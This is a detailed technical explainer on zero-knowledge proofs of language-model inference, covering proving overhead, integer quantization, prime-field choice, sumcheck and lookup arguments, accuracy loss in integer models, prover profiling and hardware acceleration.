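With the best systems, proving an AI model's output now takes less than 1,000 times as much computation as producing it. FlashProve's overhead is below 100 times on Anthropic's measurements, and would probably stay below 200 with a much better baseline. Sable's is about 90 times against a fast inference engine, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. The commonly quoted figure of 1,000 times or more was true of zkLLM, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proofs of inference as historically "many orders of magnitude slower" than inference itself.

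The old figure is closer to the truth for a provider that proves one request at a time. FlashProve's throughput then drops from 111 to 17 tokens per second, which raises the overhead from a factor of 72 to about 460. The old figure also still holds for fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own data. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

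Even with a 72-fold overhead, a provider that wanted to prove every request with FlashProve would need at least 72 GPUs generating proofs for each GPU busy processing prompts.

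## Turning a language model into arithmetic that can be proved

Most of the proofs timed above cover an integer version of the model, in which every value is a whole number and every rounding follows a fixed rule. Some conversion steps reduce the model's accuracy or serving speed even before any proving begins.

### Why floating-point results vary

Models normally compute in floating point, a format that stores a number as a few leading digits and an exponent, like 1.23 × 10³. It can hold both huge and tiny numbers, but an addition may lose digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 is rounded from 1,253.4 to 1,250. The result can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

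*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows how this can change what a model writes. The company ran the open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B 1,000 times on the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman. The software always picked the highest-scoring token, so the replies should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

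Thinking Machines attributes the variation in a model's replies to batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and its software splits long sums into parts in a way that depends on how many requests there are. A user's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server was. When the company used software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, 1,000 replies to the same prompt were identical. A more common explanation is that the many processors on a GPU finish in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

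A proof has to match the computer's calculation exactly. With floating point, the prover would have to fix the order of every addition and prove the rounding after each one. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier system based on floating-point circuits that needed thousands of relations to prove divisions and exponentials. Whole numbers are much easier to handle because their exact sum is the same in any order, so the prover has to account for only one rounding, at the end.

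### From decimals to whole numbers

Quantization replaces each number with a whole number and a scale that many numbers share. Qu and colleagues write this as

$$x = S(q - z),$$

where *x* is the original number, *S* the scale, *q* the whole number and *z* an offset. With a scale of 0.1 and no offset, 1.2 becomes 12 and 3.4 becomes 34. Their product is 408, in units of 0.01. To get back to units of 0.1, the software divides by 10 and rounds to 41, which stands for 4.1 instead of the exact 4.08. Without this rescaling, the numbers would grow at every layer.

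Rounding is neither addition nor multiplication, but a prover can show that it was done correctly using little else. It adds half the divisor and divides with a remainder:

$$408 + 5 = 10 \times 41 + 3.$$

The prover supplies the 41 and shows that the remainder lies between 0 and 9. No other whole number would pass.

In *Sable*, the weights and the inputs to matrix products are whole numbers from −127 to 127. The running total that passes from layer to layer is stored in 24 bits. Each row of activations (the values computed for a particular input) and each column of weights has a single scale, so the software can add up the products exactly and apply the scales once afterward. All the scales are powers of two, so rescaling just shifts binary digits.

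A single very large activation would force a coarse scale on its whole row. To avoid this, MoonMath.ai's conversion program first applies a random rotation to the model, which spreads large values over many positions without changing what the original model computes. It then runs the model on 1,024 tokens of technical text to set the scales that must stay fixed.

Because some scales are fixed, an unusual prompt could push a value out of its permitted range. The integer model then has no defined output, and an honest prover has to stop without producing a proof. *Sable* reports no such failure in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause one, but it notes that an attacker who knew the weights could search for a prompt that does.

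### Choosing a field

The proof uses arithmetic modulo a prime. Modulo 97, for example, 100 and 3 count as the same number because they differ by 97. This keeps numbers smaller than the prime however often the prover multiplies them. It also lets the verifier check whether two polynomials are the same by comparing them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points modulo a prime, so the check will almost certainly tell them apart if the prime is much larger than *d*.

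A dishonest prover can exploit a sum that exceeds the prime and wraps around to a smaller number. Suppose the model has to divide 48 by 10 and round the result to 5. The correct equation is 48 + 5 = 10 × 5 + 3. Modulo 97, the prover could claim that the answer is 15 with remainder 0, because 10 × 15 = 150 = 53 + 97. The equation holds and the remainder is in the permitted range, but the answer is three times the correct value.

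A second check prevents this by requiring the answer to lie between 0 and 8. The right-hand side then can't exceed 10 × 8 + 9 = 89, so it never wraps.

*Sable* uses the prime 2,130,706,433, slightly less than 2³¹, and the same trick would work there without such limits. When the model divides by 2²⁴, adding 127 to the answer changes the total by 127 × 2²⁴, which is one less than the prime. The prover could hide the change by adding 1 to the remainder, turning a 0 into 127, the largest value on a scale from −127 to 127.

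MoonMath.ai worked out a limit for every equation in its system and tried to forge proofs. One forgery changed every token that a small model generated. The verifier rejected it, but would have accepted it if one inequality had been written in a simpler form that could wrap around.

A larger prime leaves more room for the model's intermediate values. zkLLM and zkGPT use primes of about 255 bits, which can hold any of these values, and FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime. But a computer can store a 31-bit number in a single machine word and multiply it quickly, while a 255-bit number takes several words and many more operations. Sable's 31-bit prime makes its arithmetic faster but tightly limits the size of these values. Its linear layers sum as many as 2¹⁵ products, each at most 127², so a total can reach almost 2²⁹, about a quarter of the prime.

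### Checking a matrix product at a random point

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of matrix products. Take a very small one:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The verifier could check *C* by multiplying *A* and *B* again, but that would defeat the purpose. Instead, it treats *C* as a polynomial. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and define

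$$C(r,s) = 19(1-r)(1-s) + 22(1-r)s + 43r(1-s) + 50rs.$$

If *r* and *s* are 0 or 1, this gives an entry of the matrix. But the formula also works for other numbers. Suppose the verifier randomly picks the point (2, 3). The matrix has no row 2 or column 3, but the formula gives a mixture of all four entries:

$$C(2,3) = 38 - 66 - 172 + 300 = 100 \equiv 3 \pmod{97}.$$

The prover now has to show that *A* and *B* lead to the same number. Mixing the two rows of *A* in the same way, with weights −1 and 2, gives the numbers 5 and 6. Mixing the two columns of *B*, with weights −2 and 3, gives 8 and 10. The rule for multiplying matrices still holds for these mixtures, so the claim becomes

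$$5 \times 8 + 6 \times 10 = 100 \equiv 3 \pmod{97}.$$

This is a claim about a sum, and sumcheck reduces it to a claim about a single product. The expression 5 + *x* equals 5 at *x* = 0 and 6 at *x* = 1, and 8 + 2*x* equals 8 and 10. The prover multiplies them and sends the resulting polynomial,

$$g(x) = (5+x)(8+2x) = 40 + 18x + 2x^2.$$

The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, which is 3 modulo 97, as claimed. It then picks a random challenge, say *x* = 4. Here *g*(4) = 144, which is 47 modulo 97. If the prover was honest, this must equal the mixture of *A*'s entries at (2, 4) times the mixture of *B*'s entries at (4, 3). The two mixtures are 9 and 16, and 9 × 16 = 144.

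For a sum of two terms, this saves nothing. But each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 1,024 terms takes ten rounds, and the prover sends only three coefficients in each.

Suppose the prover changes the last entry of *C* from 50 to 51. The formula then gives 106 at the point (2, 3), which is 9 modulo 97. The true polynomial *g* no longer works, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover has to invent another polynomial, such as 43 + 18*x* + 2*x*², whose values at 0 and 1 are 43 and 63 and add up to 106. This passes the first check. At *x* = 4, however, it gives 147, while the verifier computes 9 × 16 = 144. These are 50 and 47 modulo 97, so the verifier rejects the proof.

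The prover could get lucky in two ways. If the verifier had picked 0 for the row or the column, which happens at 193 of the 9,409 possible points (about 2%), the false entry would have had no weight in the mixture. Otherwise, the prover can choose a false polynomial that matches the true one at two values of *x* and hope that the challenge is one of them, which is another 2% chance. Sable makes such luck practically impossible by picking its sumcheck challenges from an extended field with about 2¹²⁴ elements. Its 31-bit prime would be too small by itself, because a prover working alone can retry billions of times.

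In *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, Thaler (2013) showed that such a proof adds little to the work of multiplying the matrices. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices took 2.17 seconds, and generating the prover's messages took another 0.03 seconds. For 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, the times were 18.23 and 0.13 seconds. The proof's share shrinks because multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, while the prover's additional work grows only with *n*².

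Proving a whole model takes dozens of times as long as running it, even though the model consists mostly of matrix products and proving a matrix product adds about 1% to the work of computing it.

The overhead in Thaler's test was negligible partly because he compared the prover with a simple program that did one step at a time. The 1,024-row product takes about two billion operations, which an A100 at its peak speed for 16-bit numbers could do in about 7 microseconds. The additional 0.03 seconds would no longer be negligible unless the prover had sped up by a similar factor. His verifier also had both matrices, so the prover didn't have to commit to or hide anything. But the most important difference is that a language model performs other operations between the matrix products.

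### Lookup tables for the other steps

Between its matrix products, a transformer uses exponentials, square roots and other functions that are awkward to build from additions and multiplications. If the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, software can calculate every possible result beforehand and store them all in a table. The prover then has to show that each input-output pair it used appears in the table.

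A lookup argument does this for all the pairs together. Take a table that contains only the values 0, 1, 4 and 9, and suppose the prover used 4, 9 and 4. It states how often it used each value, and the verifier checks the following equation at a random number *Z*:

$$\frac{1}{Z-4}+\frac{1}{Z-9}+\frac{1}{Z-4} = \frac{2}{Z-4}+\frac{1}{Z-9}.$$

If the prover had used a 5, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/(*Z* − 5). No choice of counts on the right could produce that term, so the two sides would differ at almost every *Z*. To look up input-output pairs, the protocol combines each pair into one number by adding a random multiple of the output to the input.

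These counts can wrap around too. If a prover used the value 5 exactly as many times as the prime, the false terms would add up to zero. A Sable proof for 16,384 tokens has enough lookups for this to happen, about 700 billion, which is more than 300 times the prime. *Sable* therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰ and keeps a separate count for each group.

The prover also needs lookups for rounding. To show that a remainder lies between 0 and 9, it looks the remainder up in a table of those ten numbers. In Sable, rounding one output of a matrix product typically means committing to one new value and making two lookups. The matrix product itself takes little computation to prove, but the prover must do this extra work for every output before the next step can use it.

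Softmax, for example, turns the relevance scores that attention gives to earlier tokens into weights that add up to 1. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Sable finds the highest score, subtracts every score from it and uses a table to look up *e* to the power of minus each difference. If the differences are 0, 1 and 2, the table returns 1,024, 377 and 139, because it stores results in units of 1/1,024. These add up to 1,540, so the weights are about 66%, 24% and 9%. Sable uses another table to find the reciprocal for the division.

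A prover can't lie about the highest score. If it claimed a score that was too low, at least one difference would be negative, and the table has no negative inputs. It can't claim a score that is too high either, because it has to prove which token received that score.

Normalization rescales a list of numbers by dividing it by a kind of average size, which involves a square root. Sable uses a table for this as well. Qu and colleagues let the prover supply the root and then check it with inequalities. If *y* is the square root of *x* rounded to the nearest whole number, then

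$$(2y-1)^2 \le 4x < (2y+1)^2.$$

For *x* = 50 and *y* = 7, this becomes 169 ≤ 200 < 225, which is true. For *y* = 8, it fails because 225 is greater than 200. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* takes a similar approach but rounds the root down. Qu and colleagues also merge successive roundings, so computing the mean, the variance and its square root takes one range check instead of three. Rounding once at the end is at least as accurate as rounding three times.

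The remaining function, the activation function, acts on one number at a time, so it is the easiest to put in a table. Sable's table for it has 32,769 entries.

Another option is to change the model so that it needs fewer of these functions. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with quadratic activation functions and a form of attention without softmax. The factors that normalization still requires enter the proof as public inputs, so the proof covers only additions and multiplications. However, the proof doesn't show that those factors are correct. In the experiments, they came from the original networks without any proof. The method also requires a model of this special type, so it doesn't help with the models that people already use.

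### From the reply back to the prompt

The sumcheck example did not prove that the mixture of *A*'s entries is 9 or that the mixture of *B*'s entries is 16. In a language model, *B* might hold the weights. The provider has already committed to those, so the prover can show that the committed weights give 16 at the chosen point. *A* would hold the results of the previous step, which the verifier has never seen. The prover must therefore prove the claim about *A* next, and that proof ends in a claim about the step before that.

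Liang and colleagues write the resulting chain, for a model whose layers produce the values *V*₁ to *V*_L from the input *V*₀, as

$$\text{claim about } V_L \Rightarrow \text{claim about } V_{L-1} \Rightarrow \cdots \Rightarrow \text{claim about } V_0.$$

The chain starts with the tokens of the reply. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the prover shows that no other token in the vocabulary scored higher. For Qwen2.5-32B, that means about 152,000 comparisons per reply token. If the model picks at random, *Sable* turns the scores into whole-number weights and lays them end to end as segments of a line. A number derived partly from the client's nonce marks a point on the line, and the prover shows that the point falls in the chosen token's segment.

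From there, the claims lead back through the 64 layers to the embedding. Lookups and roundings also produce claims about a mixture of values at a random point, and further sumchecks combine them. The verifier never recomputes a layer. At the end, it needs only the tokens, which it already has, and the committed embedding table.

*Sable* goes through the model twice because the prover has to commit to its values before it learns the challenges. On the first pass, the prover runs the layers forward, commits to their intermediate values and counts the lookups. After that, it derives the random numbers for the lookups and works backward from the reply. A proof for 16,384 tokens involves about 600 billion committed values, far too many to keep in memory, so the prover recomputes each layer's values on the way back.

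The order of these passes also affects the wait. A prover could in principle start the first pass while the model is still generating its reply, but it can't start the backward pass until the reply is complete and it has committed to every layer.

### What the integer model loses

MoonMath.ai compared its integer models with the original 16-bit versions and with versions in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that providers already use. *Sable* uses Wikipedia text to measure how often each version's highest-scoring token matched that of the 16-bit model, and how much its perplexity rose. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

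| Model | Version | Same top token | Rise in perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16-bit | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | 95.5% | 0.7% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | Integer | 86.3% | 8.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16-bit | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | 94.8% | 0.5% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | Integer | 82.4% | 6.6% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16-bit | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
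| | FP8 | 95.9% | 0.3% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | Integer | 88.7% | 1.9% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks a different token at about one position in seven, and its perplexity is 8.3% higher. That is a much larger change than FP8 causes. Test scores fall far less, staying within 1.7 points of the 16-bit model's on both Qwen3 models and 1.4 points on Qwen2.5-32B. Many of the different tokens are probably just as good, like the two ways of giving Feynman's birthplace.

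The scores don't capture every change. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B started 527 of its 1,319 answers in a chatty, step-by-step style, while the 16-bit version did so only 92 times. An auditor who has evaluated the 16-bit model therefore can't assume the integer version behaves the same, and should evaluate the version the proof covers.

FlashProve seems to lose less accuracy. *Sable* reports that FlashProve's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. But FlashProve uses a different model, and its developers ran no task benchmarks, so it is hard to say how much better it is.

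To find the cause of the loss, MoonMath.ai made one step of the Qwen2.5-32B computation more precise at a time. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for the queries and keys, the numbers from which attention computes its scores, removed 37% of the gap in perplexity. Replacing the softmax tables with floating-point arithmetic didn't help. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which tested nine language models, also found that accuracy depends more on the precision of the activations than on the precision of the weights. But it found that fixed-precision lookup tables can cause most of the loss. The two results are compatible if Sable's tables are detailed enough, and its table of exponentials has more than eight million entries.

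More precision would make the proofs slower because the scores would no longer fit the table of exponentials, and the prover would have to round each one first. MoonMath.ai estimates that 12-bit queries and keys would increase proving time by 30% for 4,096 tokens and by 68% for 16,384. Better choices of scale can narrow the gap without affecting the proof. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, dividing the available precision more evenly between queries and keys removed about half of it.

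### Serving the model that the proof covers

A provider can't serve the 16-bit model and then prove the reply with the integer model, because the two would soon produce different tokens and the proof would fail even if the provider was honest. If they disagreed independently at 13.7% of positions, only about 23% of replies would still match after ten tokens. The real share may be higher, since a model's predictions are usually more confident on its own text than on Wikipedia's, but few long replies would match to the end.

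A looser test, such as FlashProve's optional one, would let more honestly generated replies pass, but an exact proof requires the provider to generate the reply with the integer model.

On a busy server, users who want a provable reply currently wait longer for the reply itself as well as for the proof. *Sable* reports that, in tests of Qwen2.5-32B on one GPU, the integer model generated 428.5 tokens per second for 32 users, against 542 for the FP8 version. For a single user it was slightly faster, at 27.5 tokens per second against 25.3. The integer model was much slower at reading prompts. When 32 users each sent a 4,096-token prompt, they waited 38.8 seconds for their first tokens instead of 14.6. MoonMath.ai attributes much of this gap to its own software, which handles only two prompts at a time, so a better program could probably narrow it.

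## Where the prover's time goes and what can reduce it

Xia and colleagues give four reasons why proving a model takes much longer than running it. Provers use arithmetic that AI hardware wasn't built for, they must account for every intermediate value, they must commit to all those values, and the data may not fit in a GPU's memory. To find out how much each factor slows proving, Xia and colleagues timed six publicly available provers. They also used A100 GPUs to test the seven basic operations that take up most of a prover's time.

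### How the time divides

Xia and colleagues sorted each prover's time into categories, such as building the witness, running sumchecks, making commitments and opening them. Opening a commitment means proving the value the committed data give at a particular point. In the matrix example above, the prover had to open a commitment to show that the mixture of weights was 16.

| Prover | What it proved | Largest measured share of the time |
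|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, 1,024 tokens | Opening commitments, 35.9% |
| zkLLM | One layer of the same model, 2,048 tokens | Building the witness, 44.0% |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 270M | Lookups and sumchecks that its timers can't separate, 45–63% |
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, 64 tokens | Opening commitments, 46.7% |
| Expander | One transformer block | Sumchecks, 80–85% |
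| ZKTorch | One fully connected block | Making commitments, 56.3% |

The sixth prover, VeriDP, proves a form of privacy-preserving training for small networks. It spent almost no time on commitments or on the witness.

No single step dominates the prover's time, and the slowest step can change with the length of the input. When the prompt for zkLLM grew from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the total time for the layer rose from 33.6 to 47.8 seconds. Most of the increase came from building the witness, which took about 11 seconds for the shorter prompt and 21 for the longer one. Openings took about 12 seconds both times, so their share of the total fell from 35.9% to 25.5%.

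These shares are more informative than the times themselves. At 47.8 seconds per layer, all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes, nearly twice as long as zkLLM reports for a model with 13 billion parameters.

MoonMath.ai made a similar profile of Sable, using eight layers of Qwen2.5-32B. *Sable* gives the following times per layer.

| Phase | Main work | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
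| Commit pass | Run the layer, then encode and hash its values | 0.26 s | 1.22 s |
| Prove pass | Sumchecks and lookups | 1.01 s | 4.18 s |
| Final passes | Rebuild the values and open the commitments | 0.30 s | 1.10 s |

The prove pass takes about 64% of the time at both lengths. In a slightly earlier version of the prover, this pass took 0.90 seconds per layer for 4,096 tokens. Preparing data took 0.27 seconds of that, the layer's fully connected part 0.13, softmax 0.12 and preparing openings 0.10. With four times as many tokens (16,384), softmax took 1.25 seconds, about ten times as long, because its work depends on the number of token pairs.

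The GPU was busy 88% to 96% of the time during Sable's prove pass, so keeping it busier can't make that pass much faster. A large speedup would require either less work or faster arithmetic.

### Arithmetic without tensor cores

Modern GPUs contain tensor cores, circuits that quickly multiply small matrices of low-precision numbers. They give an A100 its peak of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Provers mostly use the GPU's ordinary integer units instead. Xia and colleagues measured a maximum of about 19 trillion integer instructions per second on these units, and multiplying two numbers modulo a prime takes several instructions.

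The size of the prime greatly affects the prover's speed. Multiplying two 255-bit numbers in the simplest way takes 64 multiplications of 32-bit words, while multiplying two 31-bit numbers takes only one. A 31-bit number also takes an eighth of the memory, which helps because in some operations fetching data takes longer than the arithmetic.

| Operation | What it does | What limited its speed on the A100 |
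|---|---|---|
| Multi-scalar multiplication | Multiplies many elliptic-curve points by numbers and adds them up, to make a commitment | Arithmetic on large numbers |
| Number-theoretic transform | Converts a polynomial's coefficients into its values at many points | Irregular memory access |
| Sumcheck | Reduces a claim about a large sum to a check at one point | The rate at which the GPU can issue integer instructions |
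| Lookup | Shows that values appear in a table | Threads waiting for each other, and instruction rate |
| Hashing | Makes short fingerprints of data | Instruction rate |
| Encoding | Adds redundancy to data before hashing | Memory bandwidth |
| Field multiplication | Multiplies long lists of numbers modulo a prime | Memory bandwidth |

In this test, simple sumchecks used only 31% to 59% of the available memory bandwidth, although researchers had generally assumed that bandwidth limits them. Lookups used at most 5%. Faster memory would therefore help with encoding but do little for sumchecks or lookups. Verma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *ZKProphet* that the number-theoretic transform becomes the main cost once multi-scalar multiplication is fast, and they attributed the transform's slowness to integer arithmetic. Xia and colleagues agree that the transform can be a bottleneck but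 dispute that integer arithmetic is the cause.

A test with Expander gives a rough idea of how much time smaller numbers can save. Proving one transformer block took 13.5 to 14.2 seconds with elliptic-curve commitments and a 254-bit prime field, but 9.3 seconds with hash-based commitments and a 31-bit prime field. Making and opening commitments never took more than 5.5% of the time, so they can't account for most of the saving, which probably came from the smaller field.

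Small fields also add work. Each of Sable's random challenges consists of four 31-bit numbers, and multiplying two challenges takes 16 small multiplications. To limit this extra work, Sable uses ordinary 31-bit numbers as much as possible in the first round of every sumcheck, which handles about half of all the terms.

MoonMath.ai also made the larger multiplications faster by adding four products before reducing the total modulo the prime. This raised the rate from 255 to 371 billion multiplications per second, although the instruction count had implied no gain. The sumcheck for the fully connected part of a layer took only 10% less time, 36.6 milliseconds instead of 40.8, because it also does other work.

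The more ambitious remedy is to use the tensor cores for the proof. A program can split large numbers into small pieces, multiply the pieces as matrices, and recombine the results. *TensorZKP* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites sumchecks and encoding in this way and leaves the reductions modulo the prime to the ordinary cores. Its prover handled a circuit with about 34 million multiplications in 0.215 seconds, 36 times faster than the best earlier GPU programs. This is strong evidence that tensor cores can speed up a complete prover, but the test used a general circuit. A language model's lookups and enormous witness could slow the prover down.

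### The witness

A prover has to account for all of a model's intermediate values, while a program that only runs the model can discard most of them as soon as the next step has used them. For one sequence of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, Sable commits to about 117 billion values. About 34 billion are the model's weights, committed in advance, and nearly all the rest are the witness, which comes to about 20 million values per token. The proof also makes 108 billion lookups.

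For 16,384 tokens, the witness has roughly 18 times as many values as the model has weights, and it would fill several terabytes. Similarly, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total to prove one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model. VeriLoRA fits on an 80 GB GPU only because it handles one layer at a time.

Sable recomputes most of its witness instead of storing it. Computing one layer's witness takes about 0.042 seconds for 4,096 tokens, and the prover does this three times per layer. Across all layers, that adds up to about 8 seconds, or 9% of the 92.5-second proof. In the zkLLM test, building the witness accounted for up to 44% of the time. Sable's share is lower partly because it recomputes the witness with the same integer programs that run the model.

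It would be better still if inference produced the witness with no extra work. Xia and colleagues suggest running the model in a number format that the proof can use directly, so that the serving GPU produces the witness as it generates the reply. The main difficulties are keeping the model accurate and getting exactly the same results on different hardware. Even then, the provider would have to store or transmit a very large amount of data, or recompute it later.

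The prover can also store the values more compactly. Song reports a prover that needs 1.51 bytes per value. At that rate, the 5.25 billion values in one of its sampled proofs would take about 8 GB, compared with 42 GB if each were stored as an 8-byte number.

A model with fewer intermediate values would also be faster to prove. In Sable, each pair of tokens in attention adds one committed value, one lookup and two equations. Some newer models use sliding-window attention in most layers, where each token attends only to a limited number of recent tokens. *Sable* notes that this would remove most of the pairs in long texts. But a provider can't apply it to an existing model just to speed up the proof, because that would change what the model computes.

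### Commitments and openings

Some provers commit to data with elliptic curves, while others, including Sable, use hashes. Hashing alone would stop the prover from changing the data later, but a verifier who checked a few random values could easily miss a single false one. The prover therefore encodes the data first. A Reed–Solomon code treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at more points than there are coefficients. Sable uses twice as many points. Any two different lists then disagree in more than half of their positions after encoding, so even a small change is easy to find.

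Encoding can take longer than hashing. In Sable's final passes for 16,384 tokens, encoding takes 0.298 seconds per layer and hashing takes 0.071. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that uses plain hashing to commit to a run of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof for the same model takes 388 seconds. The faster system relies on an assumption about the models and gives a weaker guarantee, but the comparison suggests that fingerprinting the activations accounts for a very small part of the time a full proof takes.

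Committing to the weights only once saves a lot of time. In Xia and colleagues' tests, DeepProve's one-time setup took 295 to 460 seconds, while proving a 64-token input took 270 seconds. Activations differ between inputs, so a prover has to commit to them for each one, as *zkLLMPoT* does for each audit.

A prover that reuses a commitment still has to spend time opening it. VeriLoRA took about 11.5 seconds to open the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048. Opening the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for the short input and 54.6 for the long one. Because the time for the weights is fixed, longer inputs take less time per token. The complete proof took about 0.59 seconds per token for 64 tokens and 0.12 for 2,048. Batching separate requests can also spread the fixed time across them.

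Provers can also merge openings. Suppose a prover has committed to two polynomials, *f* and *g*, and claims that they equal 12 and 30 at the same point, modulo 97. Instead of opening both, it can open one random combination of them. If the verifier picks the number 5, the prover has to show that

$$f + 5g = 12 + 5 \times 30 = 162 \equiv 65 \pmod{97}.$$

If the true value of *g* were 31, the combination would be 167, or 70 modulo 97, and the check would fail. A false claim can pass for at most one of the 97 numbers the verifier might pick. Real systems use a far larger set of numbers and merge thousands of claims. When the claims concern different points, the prover first uses another sumcheck to reduce them to claims about a single point.

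Sable merges each layer's claims before the final opening, so the prover no longer has to rebuild every layer two more times. This cut proving time by about 8% for 4,096 tokens and 12.5% for 16,384.

### Memory limits

Memory capacity often limits provers before data movement does. In Xia and colleagues' measurements, data movement took at most 8% of proving time. But proving one fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens needed at least 45 GB of memory, so it could not run on a 40 GB GPU. It took 327 seconds on an 80 GB GPU.

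DeepProve also failed on the smaller GPU, although its model has only 270 million parameters. The cause was the model's large vocabulary, not the length of the input. DeepProve worked on the larger GPU, but it needed 60 GB of the computer's main memory for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024.

Sable avoids some of these problems by recomputing values, but it still uses 72 GiB of GPU memory for a sequence of 16,384 tokens. On the same 96 GB card, it ran out of memory with a single sequence of 32,768 tokens and with a batch of eight sequences of 4,096 tokens each. This limits how far a provider can spread the fixed overhead across requests.

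Recomputing values saves memory but takes time. Sable's prover recomputes some of its hashes because they would not fit in the test machine's main memory for inputs longer than 4,096 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, keeping them there would save about 1% of the proving time.

### How much engineering alone can remove

Xia and colleagues also tried to speed up zkLLM without changing its hardware or basic method. They made four changes one after another and timed the proof of one layer with 1,024 tokens.

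| Change | Effect on proving time |
|---|---|
| Keep the prover running instead of restarting it for each stage | 2.3 s faster |
| Use a different algorithm for multi-scalar multiplication in the openings | 1.3 s slower |
| Keep the values as whole numbers while building the witness | 2.2 s slower |
| Keep intermediate values on the GPU instead of writing them to disk | 1.3 s faster |

Together, the changes reduced the time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. The second change used Pippenger's algorithm, which groups terms so they can share additions. The algorithm adds a fixed amount of work, so it can save time only on large sums. In this test, the large openings took as long as before and the small ones became 33% slower. The third change saved 4.8 seconds on another server, perhaps because several users were competing for its disk.

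This is weak evidence about the limits of engineering in general, because the researchers tested only four changes to one prover. They say the result doesn't set a bound. MoonMath.ai had more success with Sable. Its engineers removed many of the points where the GPU had to wait for the CPU. They also recorded the GPU's instructions for one layer and replayed them for the other layers of the same shape. Together, these changes cut the proving time for 4,096 tokens from 134 to 101 seconds. For 16,384 tokens, replaying the instructions only cut the time from 503 to 497 seconds, because the GPU was already busy almost all the time.

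Some of MoonMath.ai's attempts also failed. Splitting one step among more threads slowed it from 40.8 to 52.6 milliseconds. A compiler made the witness faster to build but slowed the whole proof and increased the prover's memory use by 9.5 GiB.

*Sable* also estimates how much faster its prover could run. Before building the prover, MoonMath.ai counted the operations it would need and calculated how long they should take. On the GPU it used, the predicted time for 4,096 tokens was 37.7 seconds, but the proof took 92.5. For 16,384 tokens, the predicted time was 254 seconds, and the proof took 398. The estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. But even if they are right and better software brought the prover down to the predicted times, the 4,096-token proof would still take about 20 times as long as running the model on Sable's own engine.

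### Faster chips

Speeding up one part of a proof often has a disappointing effect on the whole. If an operation takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole proof becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

Speeding up one operation reduces only that operation's share of the proving time, a limit known as Amdahl's law. If an operation takes 40% of the time and becomes ten times faster, the whole proof becomes only 1/(0.6 + 0.04) = 1.56 times faster. Even if the operation took no time, the proof would be only 1.67 times faster.

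*Chimera* (Farheen and Tsoutsos, 2026) describes a GPU program for sumchecks that is subject to this limit. According to Xia and colleagues, the program makes sumchecks nearly eight times faster but the complete proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster, because making commitments becomes the next bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, those figures are consistent with sumchecks originally taking between a quarter and a little under half of the prover's time.

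Under this law, the larger the speedup engineers want, the less time they can leave in steps they don't improve. A Sable proof takes about 50 times as long as the inference it covers. To make the proof as fast as inference, engineers would have to speed up every part of it, because even a step that takes only 2% of the proving time already takes as long as running the model.

Custom chips could in principle speed up all the steps together. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty hardware acceleration designs, including GPU programs, reconfigurable chips and chips built only for proofs. The UniZK chip design is reported to be 46 times faster than a GPU on average on its own benchmarks. If the same factor applied to Sable, a proof of 4,096 tokens would take about 2 seconds.

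There is little reason to expect that exact gain. Only three of the twenty designs had been tested on a machine-learning workload, and all three tests used convolutional networks, which mostly process images and are much smaller than today's language models. *ZK-Flex* (Putra, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the three, a reconfigurable design that is 5 to 11 times faster than earlier accelerators. Another, LegoZK, was tested only in simulation. None of these tests shows how a chip would handle a witness of 83 billion values.

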